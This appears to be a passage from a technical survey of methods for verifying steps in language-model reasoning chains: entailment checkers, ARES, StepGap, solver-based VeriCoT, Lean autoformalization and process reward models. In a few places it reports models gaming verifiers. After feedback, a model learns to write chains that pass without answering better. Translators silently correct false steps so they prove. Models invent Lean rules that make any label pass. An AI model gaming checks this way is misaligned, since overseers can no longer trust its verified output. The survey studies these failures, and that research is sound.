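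The researchers then sorted the items in the four datasets where people and GPT-4 differed most. People were slightly better when the conclusion took one simple step, and GPT-4 was clearly better when it took several. The workers may have had an incentive to hurry, which would have hurt their results on the long items. More than half the items lacked a fact that the conclusion needed. Sometimes the missing fact was general knowledge, which a reader can fairly supply. In about a quarter of items it was specific to the situation, such as whether the clinic belonged to the network, and nobody could infer it. People and GPT-4 did about equally well on these items, and both tended to make up the missing detail, which would lead a checker to accept S2.

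Sanyal and colleagues also trained an open model, Flan-T5, to judge entailment. It scored 0.78 on the full datasets, compared with 0.79 for GPT-4. They used it to filter chains of thought. A language model wrote several chains for each question, and Flan-T5 scored how well each chain's reasoning supported its answer. They took the final answer from a vote among the ten highest-scoring chains. This raised accuracy by an average of 6% on three multiple-choice datasets, but by only about 1.5% for ChatGPT, one of the stronger models they tried. The filter treats the whole explanation as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis, so a chain still passes if its explanation contains a non sequitur like S3 and the answer follows from it.

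### Factual support and logical support

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* introduces REVEAL, a dataset for testing step checkers on real chains. Its main part has 1,002 answers by three language models to 704 open-domain questions, with 3,360 steps. Annotators first decided whether each step was relevant to the answer, and almost all were. They compared factual claims with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and marked them as fully supported, partly supported, contradicted or unsupported. They marked inferences as correct or incorrect on the assumption that every stated fact was true, but gave no verdict on an inference that came after an incorrect one, so REVEAL does not settle how to label propagated errors.

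Five people labelled each step, and their agreement was modest. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for logical ones. The researchers moved 18% of the chains to a separate set because they contained at least one step on which no three annotators agreed.

An NLI classifier with 11 billion parameters was the best of six tools at deciding whether a Wikipedia paragraph supported a step. It was the worst of five at deciding whether a step followed from earlier ones:

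| Tool | Supported by the paragraph | Follows from earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| NLI classifier | 88.4 | 47.3 |
| PaLM 2 (prompted) | 85.9 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM (prompted) | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 (prompted) | 81.4 | 59.4 |

These are macro-F1 scores multiplied by 100. About 80% of the logical steps were correct, so a program that approved every step would have scored about 44, barely below the NLI classifier. The classifier rejected too many steps, while the prompted models approved too many. The researchers concluded that training on simple factual claims does not prepare a model for complex logical structures. Such NLI classifiers are therefore better suited to checking a claim against a document than to finding non sequiturs.

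A step correctly judged "unsupported" can still be true. The researchers examined 40 factual steps that annotators had marked unsupported and found that 21 were true. For 13 of those, the paragraph was relevant but the reader needed further knowledge or reasoning, such as knowing which football teams play in Spain's La Liga.

PaLM 2 still judged whole chains better when it labelled the steps one at a time and a program combined the labels. Its macro-F1 was 76.4 with this method, compared with 61.9 when it judged each chain in a single pass.

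### ARES and propagated errors

You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, designed a method for steps like S4. Called ARES, it judges each step only from claims that have survived so far, and it treats survival as a matter of probability. It works as follows:

1. Keep each given fact with a fixed probability, 0.95 in the main experiments.
2. Ask an entailment model how probable it is that the kept claims entail the next step, and record the answer.
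3. Keep the step with that probability, and otherwise drop it.
4. Repeat 2 and 3 to the end of the chain.
5. Run the whole procedure N times. A step's score is the average of its recorded probabilities.

In the clinic chain, suppose that all the given facts, S1 and S2 always survive. The entailment model gives S3 a probability of 0.1, so S3 survives in about one run in ten. S4 scores 0.95 in the runs with S3 and 0.05 in the others. Its average is

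0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14

whereas a check against all the earlier text gives 0.95. ARES would flag both S3 and S4 at any threshold above 0.14. The average doesn't reveal that S4 is good reasoning from a bad premise, although the two scores that go into it do.

Calculating the average exactly would mean summing over every combination of kept and dropped claims, each weighted by its probability. With 20 earlier claims, that is over a million combinations, so ARES estimates the average from samples.

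#### What the guarantee covers

The "guarantees" in the paper's title concern this sampling. For a chain with m steps, You and colleagues prove that if

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every step's estimated score is within ε of its exact score. The proof takes a few lines. Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of N independent values between 0 and 1 misses its true mean by ε or more with probability at most 2exp(−2Nε²). The chance that any of m steps misses is at most m times that, and setting this equal to δ gives the formula. For ten steps, with ε and δ both 0.1, N is 265. In practice the program needs far fewer calls to the model, because many runs contain the same combination of claims and it can reuse the answer.

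The "exact score" is the one that the same entailment model would produce with unlimited samples. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a step with a score of 0.95 has a 95% chance of being sound. If the entailment model is prone to the post hoc fallacy and gives S3 a probability of 0.9, S4's score rises to 0.86 and the guarantee still holds. You and colleagues acknowledge that poor calibration in the entailment model can make the scores unreliable.

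Their entailment model is a prompted language model, not a traditional NLI classifier. It picks one of seven answers, which the program converts to probabilities from 1 for "very likely" to 0 for "very unlikely". "Likely" becomes 0.8 and "neutral" becomes 0.5. If the model calls S3 neutral, S3 is kept in half the runs and S4 scores 0.5. In a chain of five steps, each likely given the one before and very unlikely without it, the scores fall from 0.8 to 0.33. That may be a fair estimate of how much to trust the last step, but an annotator looking for non sequiturs might find nothing wrong with any of the five. Dropping given facts at random also lowers the scores of sound steps. For example, a step that needs six of them has all six in only 74% of runs.

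#### Results

You and colleagues tested ARES on two existing datasets and two they built themselves. Of the existing ones, PRMBench consists of solutions that its creators altered to contain errors, and DeltaBench is the collection of long chains by He and colleagues. Of the new ones, ClaimTrees has chains of abstract rules such as "if I have AZ, I can derive DG", with one necessary rule missing, and CaptainCookRecipes has cooking instructions with an ingredient missing. In both new datasets, every later step that depends on the missing item counts as unsound.

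With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the entailment model, the macro-F1 scores were:

| Method | PRMBench | DeltaBench | ClaimTrees | CaptainCookRecipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| All earlier text as premise | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Given facts only | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| ROSCOE self-consistency | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Language model judging the whole chain | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

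ARES averages 72.1% over the four datasets. None of the other methods averages more than about 57%, and taking the best of them on each dataset would give an average of 64%. On ClaimTrees, ARES scores 90.3%, and it stays at or above 89% on chains of up to 50 steps, where the other methods fall to between 30% and 40%.

Most of this lead comes from ClaimTrees and CaptainCookRecipes, which the researchers designed to contain propagated errors. The labels in both datasets also penalise any method that approves a step like S4 because it follows from S3. On PRMBench, ARES is level with a language model that judges the whole chain, and on DeltaBench it is level with a method that uses all the earlier text. You et al. explain that propagated errors are less common in PRMBench and DeltaBench and that annotators did not always mark them.

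The choice of entailment model also makes a large difference. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, ARES averaged only 59%, and the researchers noticed that this model often classified steps as entailed when they were not. These tests ran ROSCOE and ReCEval with the same prompted models instead of their original NLI classifiers, so their scores don't show how the original tools would have performed.

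In a further test, each method chose between an original PRMBench solution and its altered copy. When the choice depended on the last step's score, ARES picked the original 66% of the time, compared with 24% for the method that uses all the earlier text. When it depended on the average score over all steps, the figures were 73% and 79%, a difference within the margin of error. Carrying doubt forward from earlier steps helps most in deciding whether to trust the end of a chain.

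### Combining NLI with a language model

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGap*, divide the work between a language model and an NLI classifier. Their checker is for questions that take several searches to answer. At each step, the model under test makes a claim, searches Wikipedia and receives some text. The checker goes through up to five stages:

1. The language model checks that the step is about the right subject and relation.
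2. If the step says that the answer cannot be determined, the language model checks whether the evidence bears this out.
3. The language model checks that the retrieved text is about the right subject, and copies out a relevant quotation of 5 to 20 words.
4. The NLI classifier tests whether the quotation entails the claim.
5. If a final answer has no such quotation, the classifier tests it against passages from earlier searches, one at a time.

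A step that fails gets one of three labels: contradicted claim, irrelevant evidence or missing bridge. "Missing bridge" means the evidence is on the right subject but does not entail the claim. This is a failure of sufficiency and the closest match to S3. The fifth stage takes passages one at a time, so it can reject an answer that follows only from two of them together. The checker also approves any intermediate step it finds no quotation for, so some unsupported claims never reach the classifier.

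Two annotators labelled 181 steps, with a third settling disagreements, and 59% of the steps had a gap. StepGap's F1 for finding gaps was 72.0, compared with 70.1 for a version using only the language model and 61.7 for the NLI classifier alone. With so few steps, StepGap's margin over the language model could easily be due to chance, as Ji and colleagues say. Because gaps were so common, a checker that flagged every step would have an F1 of about 74.

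Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty steps and the share of sound steps that a checker labels correctly. It is a better measure here because a checker that flags every step scores only 50%. The reported figures are 60.6% for StepGap and 44.4% for the language-model version, but the precision and recall in the same table imply about 65% and 63%. By either set of figures, StepGap does better than chance, but the evidence that it beats a language model alone is weak. The evidence is weaker still for non sequiturs like S3, since only nine of the 181 steps had a missing bridge, and the annotators agreed less about those than about the other types.

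Ji and colleagues argue that StepGap's advantage comes from how it is built. Removing any stage lowered its F1, whereas in the language-model version, removing any one of three of the four parts they tested raised F1 by 0.8 to 1.7 points. They infer that those parts had been masking one another's errors, though changes that small on 181 steps could also be noise.

They also used the labels as a training reward, with a bonus for making the appropriate repair, such as searching again. The share of exactly correct answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rose from 32.1% to 35.4%, averaged over three runs. The same settings lowered Llama-3.1-8B's share from 28.1% to 25.4%.

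*SAFE* (2026) uses a language model to check each step against the source passages before the generator writes the next one. If a step fails, the model sends back a diagnosis, and the generator revises the step before continuing. ARES would give S4 a low score because S3 is doubtful. If a check like SAFE's flagged S3, the generator would rewrite S3 before writing S4.

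## Translating steps into formal logic and testing them with a solver

A logic solver can prove that a step follows, or describe a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, whereas an entailment model only estimates whether the step follows. Solvers accept only formulas, so they depend on autoformalization, the translation of text into formal logic, usually by a language model. Most problems with solvers come from this translation.

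### How a solver tests a step

The usual target is first-order logic, which has names for individual things, predicates for their properties and relations, connectives such as "not" and "if … then", and the quantifiers "for all" and "there is". Part of the clinic chain could become:

| Statement | Formula |
|---|---|
| P2 | fall(clinic) = 20 |
| P3 | for all x: if InNetwork(x), then Bonus(x) if and only if fall(x) ≥ 10 |
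| S1 | fall(clinic) ≥ 10 |
| S2 | Bonus(clinic) |

To test S1, a program uses the solver to check whether the premises and the negation of S1 can all be true together. The fall can't be both 20 and less than 10, so S1 must be true if the premises are. Z3, a widely used solver, has arithmetic built in, so there is no need to add that 20 is greater than 10.

S2 fails the same test. Z3 finds that P2, P3, S1 and "not Bonus(clinic)" can all be true together, for example if a clinic outside the network cut missed appointments by 20% and got no bonus. Z3 automates the first half of Blair's procedure, the search for counter-examples, but not the second half, because it does not estimate how likely a counter-example is.

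ReasonDiag's solver stage would flag S2. A language model translates each step and its linked premises into formal logic, and a second call turns the translation into a Python program that runs Z3. Chen and colleagues counted any small leap or unstated assumption as an error because they wanted high recall and expected a person to review the flags. (They write that such a gap gives an "unsatisfiable" result, but in the standard test it gives a satisfiable one, so this may be a slip.) This strictness probably contributes to the tool's low precision. Some users also wanted the tool to distinguish missing evidence from contradicting evidence.

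### Supplying the missing premise

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *VERICOT*, describe a checker that makes this distinction and also tries to fill the gap. VeriCoT uses Z3 and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and starts with no established statements at all. For each step:

1. The language model translates the step, reusing the vocabulary of earlier steps. If the vocabulary is too small, it declares new terms and tries again, up to three times. If that fails, the step is "untranslatable".
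2. Z3 checks whether the established statements rule the step out. If they do, the step is a "contradiction".
3. Z3 checks whether the established statements entail the step. If they do, it passes.
4. If they do neither, the language model proposes premises from the source text or from common sense. Z3 discards any that conflict with the established statements.
5. Z3 tests the step again with the remaining premises. If it still doesn't follow, it is "ungrounded".

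A chain passes only if every step passes. For S2, the model would propose InNetwork(clinic), which doesn't contradict any other premise, and Z3 could then prove the conclusion about the bonus. The output lists the added premise in ordinary words, so a reader can check whether the clinic is in the network. Everyday arguments leave far more unstated, and finding their missing premises is a separate task in argument mining.

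In Feng and colleagues' example, which involves a welfare rule, Charlie was born in 2005, and one reasoning step is that he is at most 18 in 2023. VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and the step passes. Feng and colleagues write that "Charlie is at most 15" would be a contradiction, but it wouldn't contradict the premise they give, because someone who is at most 18 may also be at most 15. The claim would only lack support unless a lower limit were added, such as that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year, minus one.

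### Encoding cause

S3, "The reminders caused the whole fall", is harder to translate. The simplest method is to invent a predicate, CausedWholeFall(reminders). Z3 finds a counterexample immediately, but only because no premise contains the new predicate.

A better translation compares what happened with what would have happened without the reminders. Let fallWithout be the percentage by which missed appointments would have fallen in that case. S3 becomes fallWithout = 0, and Z3 can return fallWithout = 5 as a sensible counter-example. The much weaker claim that the reminders helped becomes fallWithout < 20, but Z3 can return fallWithout = 20 as a counter-example to that too. The test therefore rejects both claims and doesn't show that the second is more reasonable.

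Translating S4 can cause the opposite error. A careless translator might write it as "if the clinic did not send reminders, it earned no bonus". In first-order logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, a convention called material implication. P1 says that the clinic did send reminders, so Z3 would prove this version of S4 from P1 alone, without S3. It would also prove the contrary claim, that the clinic would have earned the bonus without the reminders.

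With fallWithout, S4 does depend on S3, as it should, provided the translator also applies P3 to the imagined case without reminders. As Feng and colleagues describe it, the algorithm still adds an ungrounded step to the established statements, so VeriCoT would flag S3 and pass S4. The chain as a whole would fail, and the output would identify S3 as the cause.

### Added premises can prove too much

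Blair's point that an added conditional can make any argument valid also applies to VeriCoT. A rule that attributes any fall after the reminders entirely to them contradicts nothing in the chain, so it passes the consistency check, and Z3 then uses it to prove S3.

VeriCoT's other safeguard is a language model judge, which checks whether the source text supports each premise taken from it and whether each commonsense premise is acceptable in context. Across three datasets, the judge approved 87–96% of the premises from source texts and 84–93% of the commonsense ones, and rated 77–81% of the commonsense ones as necessary for their steps. Feng and colleagues report no human check of these ratings. Whether S3 passed would depend on whether the judge recognised a post hoc fallacy in the added rule, so the result would still depend on a language model's judgement.

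Nearly all the chains that pass VeriCoT rely on added premises. With premise generation turned off, only 0.6% to 3.3% of chains passed, depending on the dataset.

One of VeriCoT's tax-law examples shows that an added premise can assume the claim being tested. According to the source, a section of the US tax code applies to agricultural labor, and a step claims that the section's basic scope covers all agricultural labor. VeriCoT added, as common sense, the premise that the section covers anyone who performs agricultural labor. This premise has the same formula as the step's main claim, so the solver proved the claim from itself. A lawyer would want to know whether the section has exceptions. The translator had declared a term for "has exceptions", but no formula in the example used it.

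### How many chains pass

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on chains from three sources. ProofWriter has artificial puzzles made of short facts and rules, BioASQ has biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA has questions about applying tax law. They define precision as the share of passing chains whose final answer is correct. The last column below follows from their figures:

| Dataset | Questions | Chains that pass | Correct answers, passing chains | Correct answers, other chains |
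|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 400 | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 340 | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 367 | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

On ProofWriter, passing verification is a strong sign that a chain's answer is right. On the two realistic datasets, only about 86 and 56 chains passed, and their higher accuracy than the rest could be due to chance. These figures don't measure whether VeriCoT flags the right steps, because the researchers didn't have people label the steps. Most of the chains that failed verification still reached the right answer.

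Ungrounded steps were the most common failure. In a ProofWriter example, the rules imply that a mouse visits a rabbit. The chain reaches this conclusion correctly but adds that the mouse eating the tiger is the only case of one animal eating another, although the rabbit eats the dog in the text. VeriCoT rightly flags that step, even though the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

The later steps in the same example reveal a problem with the translation. A step that reads, in effect, "since the tiger visits the mouse, and any visit makes the mouse big, the mouse is big" becomes the formula "if the tiger visits the mouse, and if any visit makes the mouse big, then the mouse is big". The formula is true by logic alone, whatever the tiger does, so the solver passes the step without establishing anything about the mouse.

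VeriCoT reports a contradiction in a chain answering a BioASQ question about whether connexin hemichannels, a kind of pore in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. The chain goes from the premise that these pores admit molecules of up to 1,000 daltons to the conclusion that they admit therapeutic macromolecules. VeriCoT adds the premise that such macromolecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, which makes the two steps inconsistent.

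After each failure, the researchers gave the model the list of errors and asked it to rewrite the chain. The solver's feedback alone raised pass rates by 8 to 15 percentage points. But the model was mostly learning to write chains that pass, since its accuracy on the questions barely changed, falling by 1.7 points on ProofWriter and rising by 0.6 and 1.4 on the others.

The rewritten hemichannel chain also passes, but its printed premises can't all be true if both macromolecules and Cx43 channels exist. The premises are that macromolecules can enter a channel called Cx43, that Cx43 is a hemichannel, that nothing above 1,000 daltons can enter a hemichannel, and that macromolecules weigh more than that. The last step asserts that Cx43 channels exist, so the chain implies that macromolecules don't. Z3's consistency check doesn't rule this out, although biologists know that macromolecules exist.

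### Comparing solvers with other checkers

*Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains* (Sadeddine and Suchanek, 2025) provides the human labels that the VeriCoT tests lack. Its benchmark has 1,409 chains with 5,194 steps. Three open language models wrote 2,152 of the steps. The rest come from existing correct derivations, into which the researchers inserted errors by negating a statement, substituting an irrelevant one or deleting a premise.

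Annotators labelled each step separately for validity and groundedness. They agreed on 98.6% of labels, far more than in most of the datasets described so far. The task was unusually clear because every step lists its own premises and the standard is strict deduction.

The researchers compared several kinds of checker:

- The symbolic version of VANESSA, their own program, splits sentences at words like "and", "if" and "every", using grammatical rules. It treats two statements as the same only if the wording matches exactly.
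- The neuro-symbolic version asks an NLI model whether one short statement entails another, then passes the results to a solver.
- LINC, an existing system, has a language model translate everything into first-order logic for a theorem prover.
- The simplest neural method asks a language model directly whether the premises entail the conclusion.

The results below are for 606 steps that Llama 3 wrote for FOLIO, a set of logic problems in fairly natural English. About a third of the steps were invalid. Sadeddine and Suchanek report precision and recall for finding *valid* steps, and these approximate figures convert them into hits and false alarms for a detector of non sequiturs:

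| Checker | Invalid steps flagged | Valid steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VANESSA, symbolic | 98% | 74% |
| LINC with Llama 3 8B | 83% | 45% |
| VANESSA with Llama 3 8B | 70% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B alone | 37% | 11% |

The symbolic checker catches almost every unsound step, but it also rejects three-quarters of the sound ones because it can't recognise a paraphrase. The language model alone tends to accept unsound steps instead. LINC did best on the benchmark overall, and many of its false alarms are translation failures. For 24% of these steps it produced an error instead of a verdict, and the researchers counted those steps as unsound. Its error rate was at most 5% on ProofWriter's artificial sentences but about 45% on EntailmentBank, whose wording is more varied. On EntailmentBank, asking an NLI model directly worked better. All these models are small by current standards, so a newer translator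 might do much better.

Combining a solver with an NLI model also brings in the NLI model's mistakes. VANESSA accepted this step: all professional tennis players are athletes, Djokovic is an athlete, so Djokovic is a professional tennis player. The NLI model had labeled "Djokovic is an athlete" as entailing the conclusion, probably because it had picked up in training that Djokovic plays tennis professionally. Of the 61 invalid FOLIO steps that this version of VANESSA passed, the researchers traced 50 to the NLI model and 11 to sentence splitting.

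Sadeddine and Suchanek also found that classical logic suits natural language badly, because of both material implication and the principle of explosion, by which a contradiction entails everything. If a chain says both that missed appointments fell and that they didn't, a conventional solver can prove anything, including that the clinic earned its bonus. They wrote a solver that accepts "if A, then B" only when the proof of B needs A, and that restricts proofs from contradictions. These rules are meant to block arguments like the careless proof of S4. On ProofWriter chains with negated statements, 70% of the steps approved by a conventional solver were valid, compared with 99% for theirs.

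### Translations that correct the error

A translator can also hide a non sequitur by correcting it. For example, a chain might wrongly describe a drop from 200 missed appointments to 160 as a fall of 25%. If the translator writes 20% in the formula, the formula passes the solver's check even though the chain's calculation was wrong. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this silent correction in *FaithformBench*.

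Researchers took 12,784 steps from the error-free solutions in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark and had GPT-5.2 make each one subtly false. Three language models judged that 97.8% of the changes had worked, and people who checked 219 of them mostly agreed with GPT-5.2's verdicts. Eight models then translated the original and altered steps into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Another model tried to prove each translated statement and its negation. If it could prove the translation of an altered step, the translator had almost certainly changed the step's meaning.

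Four small models trained specifically for translation often corrected errors in the steps. Of these, Goedel translated valid steps best but also made false steps provable most often. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training models to produce correct Lean proofs. Four general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made fewer silent corrections. But they are much larger, and they were prompted not to correct mistakes and given examples of false statements translated faithfully, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from specialised training.

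The errors disappeared in several ways:

- The altered step said that 2 × 54 = 118. StepFun, a specialised model, restored the correct answer, 108.
- The altered step gave the length of a line segment as 12 instead of 13. GPT-5.2 dropped the geometry and wrote "12 = 12".
- The altered step said that a customer's change equals the amount paid *plus* the cost. Claude Opus 4.7 made this equation a premise, so the proof simply repeated it.
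- The altered step drew a false conclusion from 3ˣ = 5. Kimina, another specialised model, declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies the equation, so the conclusion followed by explosion.

Translators can also turn a valid step into a false statement. Herald, the fourth specialised model, omitted the condition that three numbers were the roots of a particular equation, and the prover then refuted an identity that holds only for those roots. A solver-based detector would wrongly flag this step.

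The benchmark gives only a lower bound on how often translations are bad. A translator that turned every valid step into "0 = 0" and every invalid one into "0 = 1" would get a perfect score while discarding the steps' content. Silent corrections could also affect more than the detector, for instance if developers trained a process reward model with its verdicts as labels.

### Proofs from made-up rules

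*ForEx* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies Lean to explanations of informal fallacies. Fifteen model configurations labelled the fallacies in 107 statements from a climate-change dataset and explained their choices. A program then turned each explanation into Lean code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made up to four attempts to repair code that failed to compile. On average, 37% of the code compiled without repair and 99% compiled after the repair attempts.

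In their example, the model classifies the statement "There's very strange things going on on planet Earth right now" as a faulty generalization. The Lean code contains a rule that a claim is a faulty generalization if it has vague evidence, lacks specificity and draws a broad conclusion. The code then assumes that all three conditions hold. The proof takes one line, and nothing in the code tests whether the rule is right or whether the statement meets the conditions.

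Depending on the configuration, 90–98% of the predicted labels came with code that passed, but only 18–23% both passed and matched a human label. Huang and colleagues state that a pass certifies only that the conclusion follows from the encoded premises, yet they treat the mismatches as plausible alternative readings. Passing is weak evidence for that, since a model could make almost any label pass by writing a suitable rule. The low match rate is not strong evidence against the models either. The models predicted roughly two or three labels per statement, while most statements had only one human label, so many predictions were bound to miss.

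### Reasoning that resists translation

A solver establishes a relation between formulas, and its result applies to the original sentences only if the translation is faithful and the added premises are acceptable. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT guarantees neither. Readers can check the added premises when they are listed in plain words, but they have to read the formula to check the translation of the step itself.

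Translation is most reliable when a text fixes the meaning of its terms, as in arithmetic, eligibility rules and category membership. S1 and S2 are of this kind. Hedged claims are harder to translate. In the tax case, VeriCoT failed to translate a remark that there "might be jurisdictional implications" because its formulas couldn't express possibility. The model deleted the remark, and the chain passed. The deletion did no harm because the argument didn't need the remark. But deleting "probably" from "the reminders probably helped" would be a serious mistake, because the word determines how much support the step needs.

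Logicians have formal systems for possibility, probability and cause, but to use them the translator would have to supply information missing from the text. Assessing S3, for example, would require data on how often missed appointments fall by 20% between February and April at similar clinics that send no reminders. Someone would have to collect that data first, since a solver can't.

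## Process reward models trained to score steps

A process reward model (PRM) learns to judge steps from labelled examples, so nobody has to translate the chain into logic or list the premises of each step. Developers have mostly built PRMs for mathematics, where a program can check final answers. The meaning of a PRM's score depends on where its labels came from, and the most common automatic labels don't measure whether a step follows from what came before it.

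### From a chain to a score for each step

Most PRMs begin as ordinary language models. The model reads the problem and the chain, and at the end of each step it outputs an estimate of the probability that the step is correct. One pass over the chain gives all the scores.

Training lowers the cross-entropy between the scores and the labels. If step i has the label yᵢ (1 for correct, 0 for faulty) and the score rᵢ, the loss for a chain is

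L = −Σ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)]

Suppose an annotator accepts S1 and S2 in the clinic chain and rejects S3, while a partly trained PRM scores them 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.05 + 0.11 + 1.61 = 1.77, and nearly all of it comes from S3. If training lowers S3's score to 0.20, the loss falls to 0.38.

S4 does not appear in this sum. In the OpenAI paper *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues deliberately labelled chains only up to the first incorrect step. This keeps the labelling effort close to that of judging a whole solution, because someone who can't just check the final answer has to look for the first mistake anyway. But a PRM trained this way never sees a labelled propagated error, so its training doesn't specify how it should score S4. *AutoPRM* (2024) instead labels every step after the first significant error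 incorrect, which teaches a PRM to reject S4 even though it follows from S3.

Developers often use PRMs for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions and the PRM picks one. This requires combining the step scores into a single score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, while other researchers take the lowest. Ten steps scored 0.95 each come to 0.60 when multiplied, but the lowest score is still 0.95, so multiplying penalises long chains. Finding a non sequitur depends on the individual step scores, not the combined score.

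### Labels from people

Lightman and colleagues' dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions that a version of GPT-4 wrote for 12,000 competition problems. Annotators saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, since the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one way of solving the problem. Before the main phase of labelling, each annotator had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test problems.

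The annotators labeled each step positive, neutral or negative. According to their instructions, a neutral step is appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contains only calculations that are easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and any other step is negative. A negative label therefore doesn't always mark a non sequitur, because a valid step could be labeled negative for containing too much algebra to verify easily.

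The researchers mainly showed annotators solutions that had a wrong answer but that their latest PRM rated highly, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer, but 73.1% of the steps were correct, since a chain usually has some correct steps before its first mistake.

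The resulting PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, more than an outcome reward model (ORM) or a majority vote among the answers. Because the ORM had been trained on different data, the researchers also trained small models on identical solutions, using labels from the large PRM instead of from annotators. Models trained on step labels did better than those trained on whole-solution labels at every amount of data. The researchers attribute this to whole-solution labels marking a chain as wrong without showing where it failed, which the ORM then has to infer.

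### Labels from rollouts

Skilled annotators are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with rollouts, which are sampled continuations of a chain. To label a step, a program cuts the chain off after that step, has a language model finish it N times, and checks the final answers. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

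Suppose the question in the clinic example is whether the clinic earned its bonus, and the right answer is yes. The program cuts the chain after S3, and seven of eight continuations end in yes. S3 gets a soft label of 7/8 = 0.875 and a hard label of 1, although it doesn't follow from anything, because S2 has already settled the question and the continuations can reach the right answer without S3.

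A rollout label estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from a given point in the chain. Wang and colleagues define a step's quality as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". This is sensible to measure if the aim is to get more answers right, but it isn't the same as validity. If the question were instead whether the reminders caused the whole fall, and the reference answer were "the evidence doesn't show this", most continuations after S3 would get it wrong. S3's label would then drop towards 0, even though the premises and the step were unchanged.

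Rollouts can also mislabel a sound step as wrong, because all eight continuations may fail if the problem is too hard for the model that writes them.

Hard labels have a further problem. If each continuation from a faulty step has a probability p of reaching the right answer, the step gets a hard label of 1 with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.1, the chance that at least one continuation reaches the correct answer is 34% for four continuations, 57% for eight and 81% for sixteen. On a yes-or-no question like the clinic's, a step would be approved 99.6% of the time if eight continuations each chose the answer by coin toss.

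One variant compares a step's rollout score with the previous step's. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) does this for software testing, and human reviewers agreed with 404 of 450 labels. S3 would probably pass this test too, because a right answer is about as likely after S3 as after S2.

Wang and colleagues checked their labels against 160 steps they labelled by hand. Hard labels were right 86% of the time with four continuations from a model based on Llama 2 70B, and less often with more continuations, as expected from the formula. The training labels came from a much smaller model and eight continuations, so they may have been less accurate. The 160 steps also came from grade-school problems, where labels based on continuations are least likely to be wrong because solutions with right answers rarely contain faulty steps.

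Their PRM is good at what its labels measure. When choosing among 256 solutions generated by Llama 2 70B for each of 500 competition problems, it picked a correct one 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for majority voting.

One of the paper's examples shows the difference between a promising step and a correct one. The problem, from a Hungarian school-leaving exam, concerns a sequence that starts at 18 and changes by a fixed amount d each time, and whose first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The solution that Wang and colleagues present as correct gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d. It should be 108 + 15d, but the PRM scored this step 0.85. The mistake doesn't affect the final answer because it cancels when the solver adds the seventh term and sets the two sums equal. Another solution, which ends with a wrong answer, incorrectly gives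 the sum as 90 + 15d, and the PRM scored that step 0.53. One example is weak evidence, but training on rollout labels would produce this preference.

### Labels from formal tools

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, use labels that measure validity. In FoVer, their method, language models write solutions directly in formal notation, and either Z3 or the proof checker Isabelle tests each step. The label applies to the formal step itself, so no translator can correct an error unnoticed before the check.

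In their example, the premises are "if A then B", "if B then C" and A, and the task is to decide whether C follows. Step 1 correctly derives B. Step 2 then claims that C follows from B and "if A then B". Z3 rejects Step 2 because it cites the wrong rule, which makes the step a non sequitur even though its conclusion is true. Since C does follow from the premises as a whole, the solution's final answer is right, and rollout-based labeling would probably mark the step as correct.

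The researchers made 40,000 labelled steps, half of them faulty, from logic puzzles and from formal proofs about grade-school word problems. They trained two small models on these steps and tested them on the ordinary-language solutions in ProcessBench. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sound step scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one, rose from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Because the baselines were the same models before training, the results show that training on formal labels helps models score ordinary-language steps, but not that it helps more than training on other labels would. In best-of-7 selection on four sets of mathematics problems, the gains were under two percentage points.

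Training on formal labels can also make a PRM too strict. One solution harmlessly rounded 5.444… to 5.44 on the way to finding a whole number. The untrained Llama model scored that step 1.00, and the trained model scored it 0.68. Every step in formal training data is either proved or wrong, so the data has no examples of defeasible support for claims like "the reminders probably helped". *VeriBound* (2026) notes that no theory explained why training on formal labels should work for reasoning that formal tools can't check, and proposes one.

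### Labels from a language model, and PRMs that explain themselves

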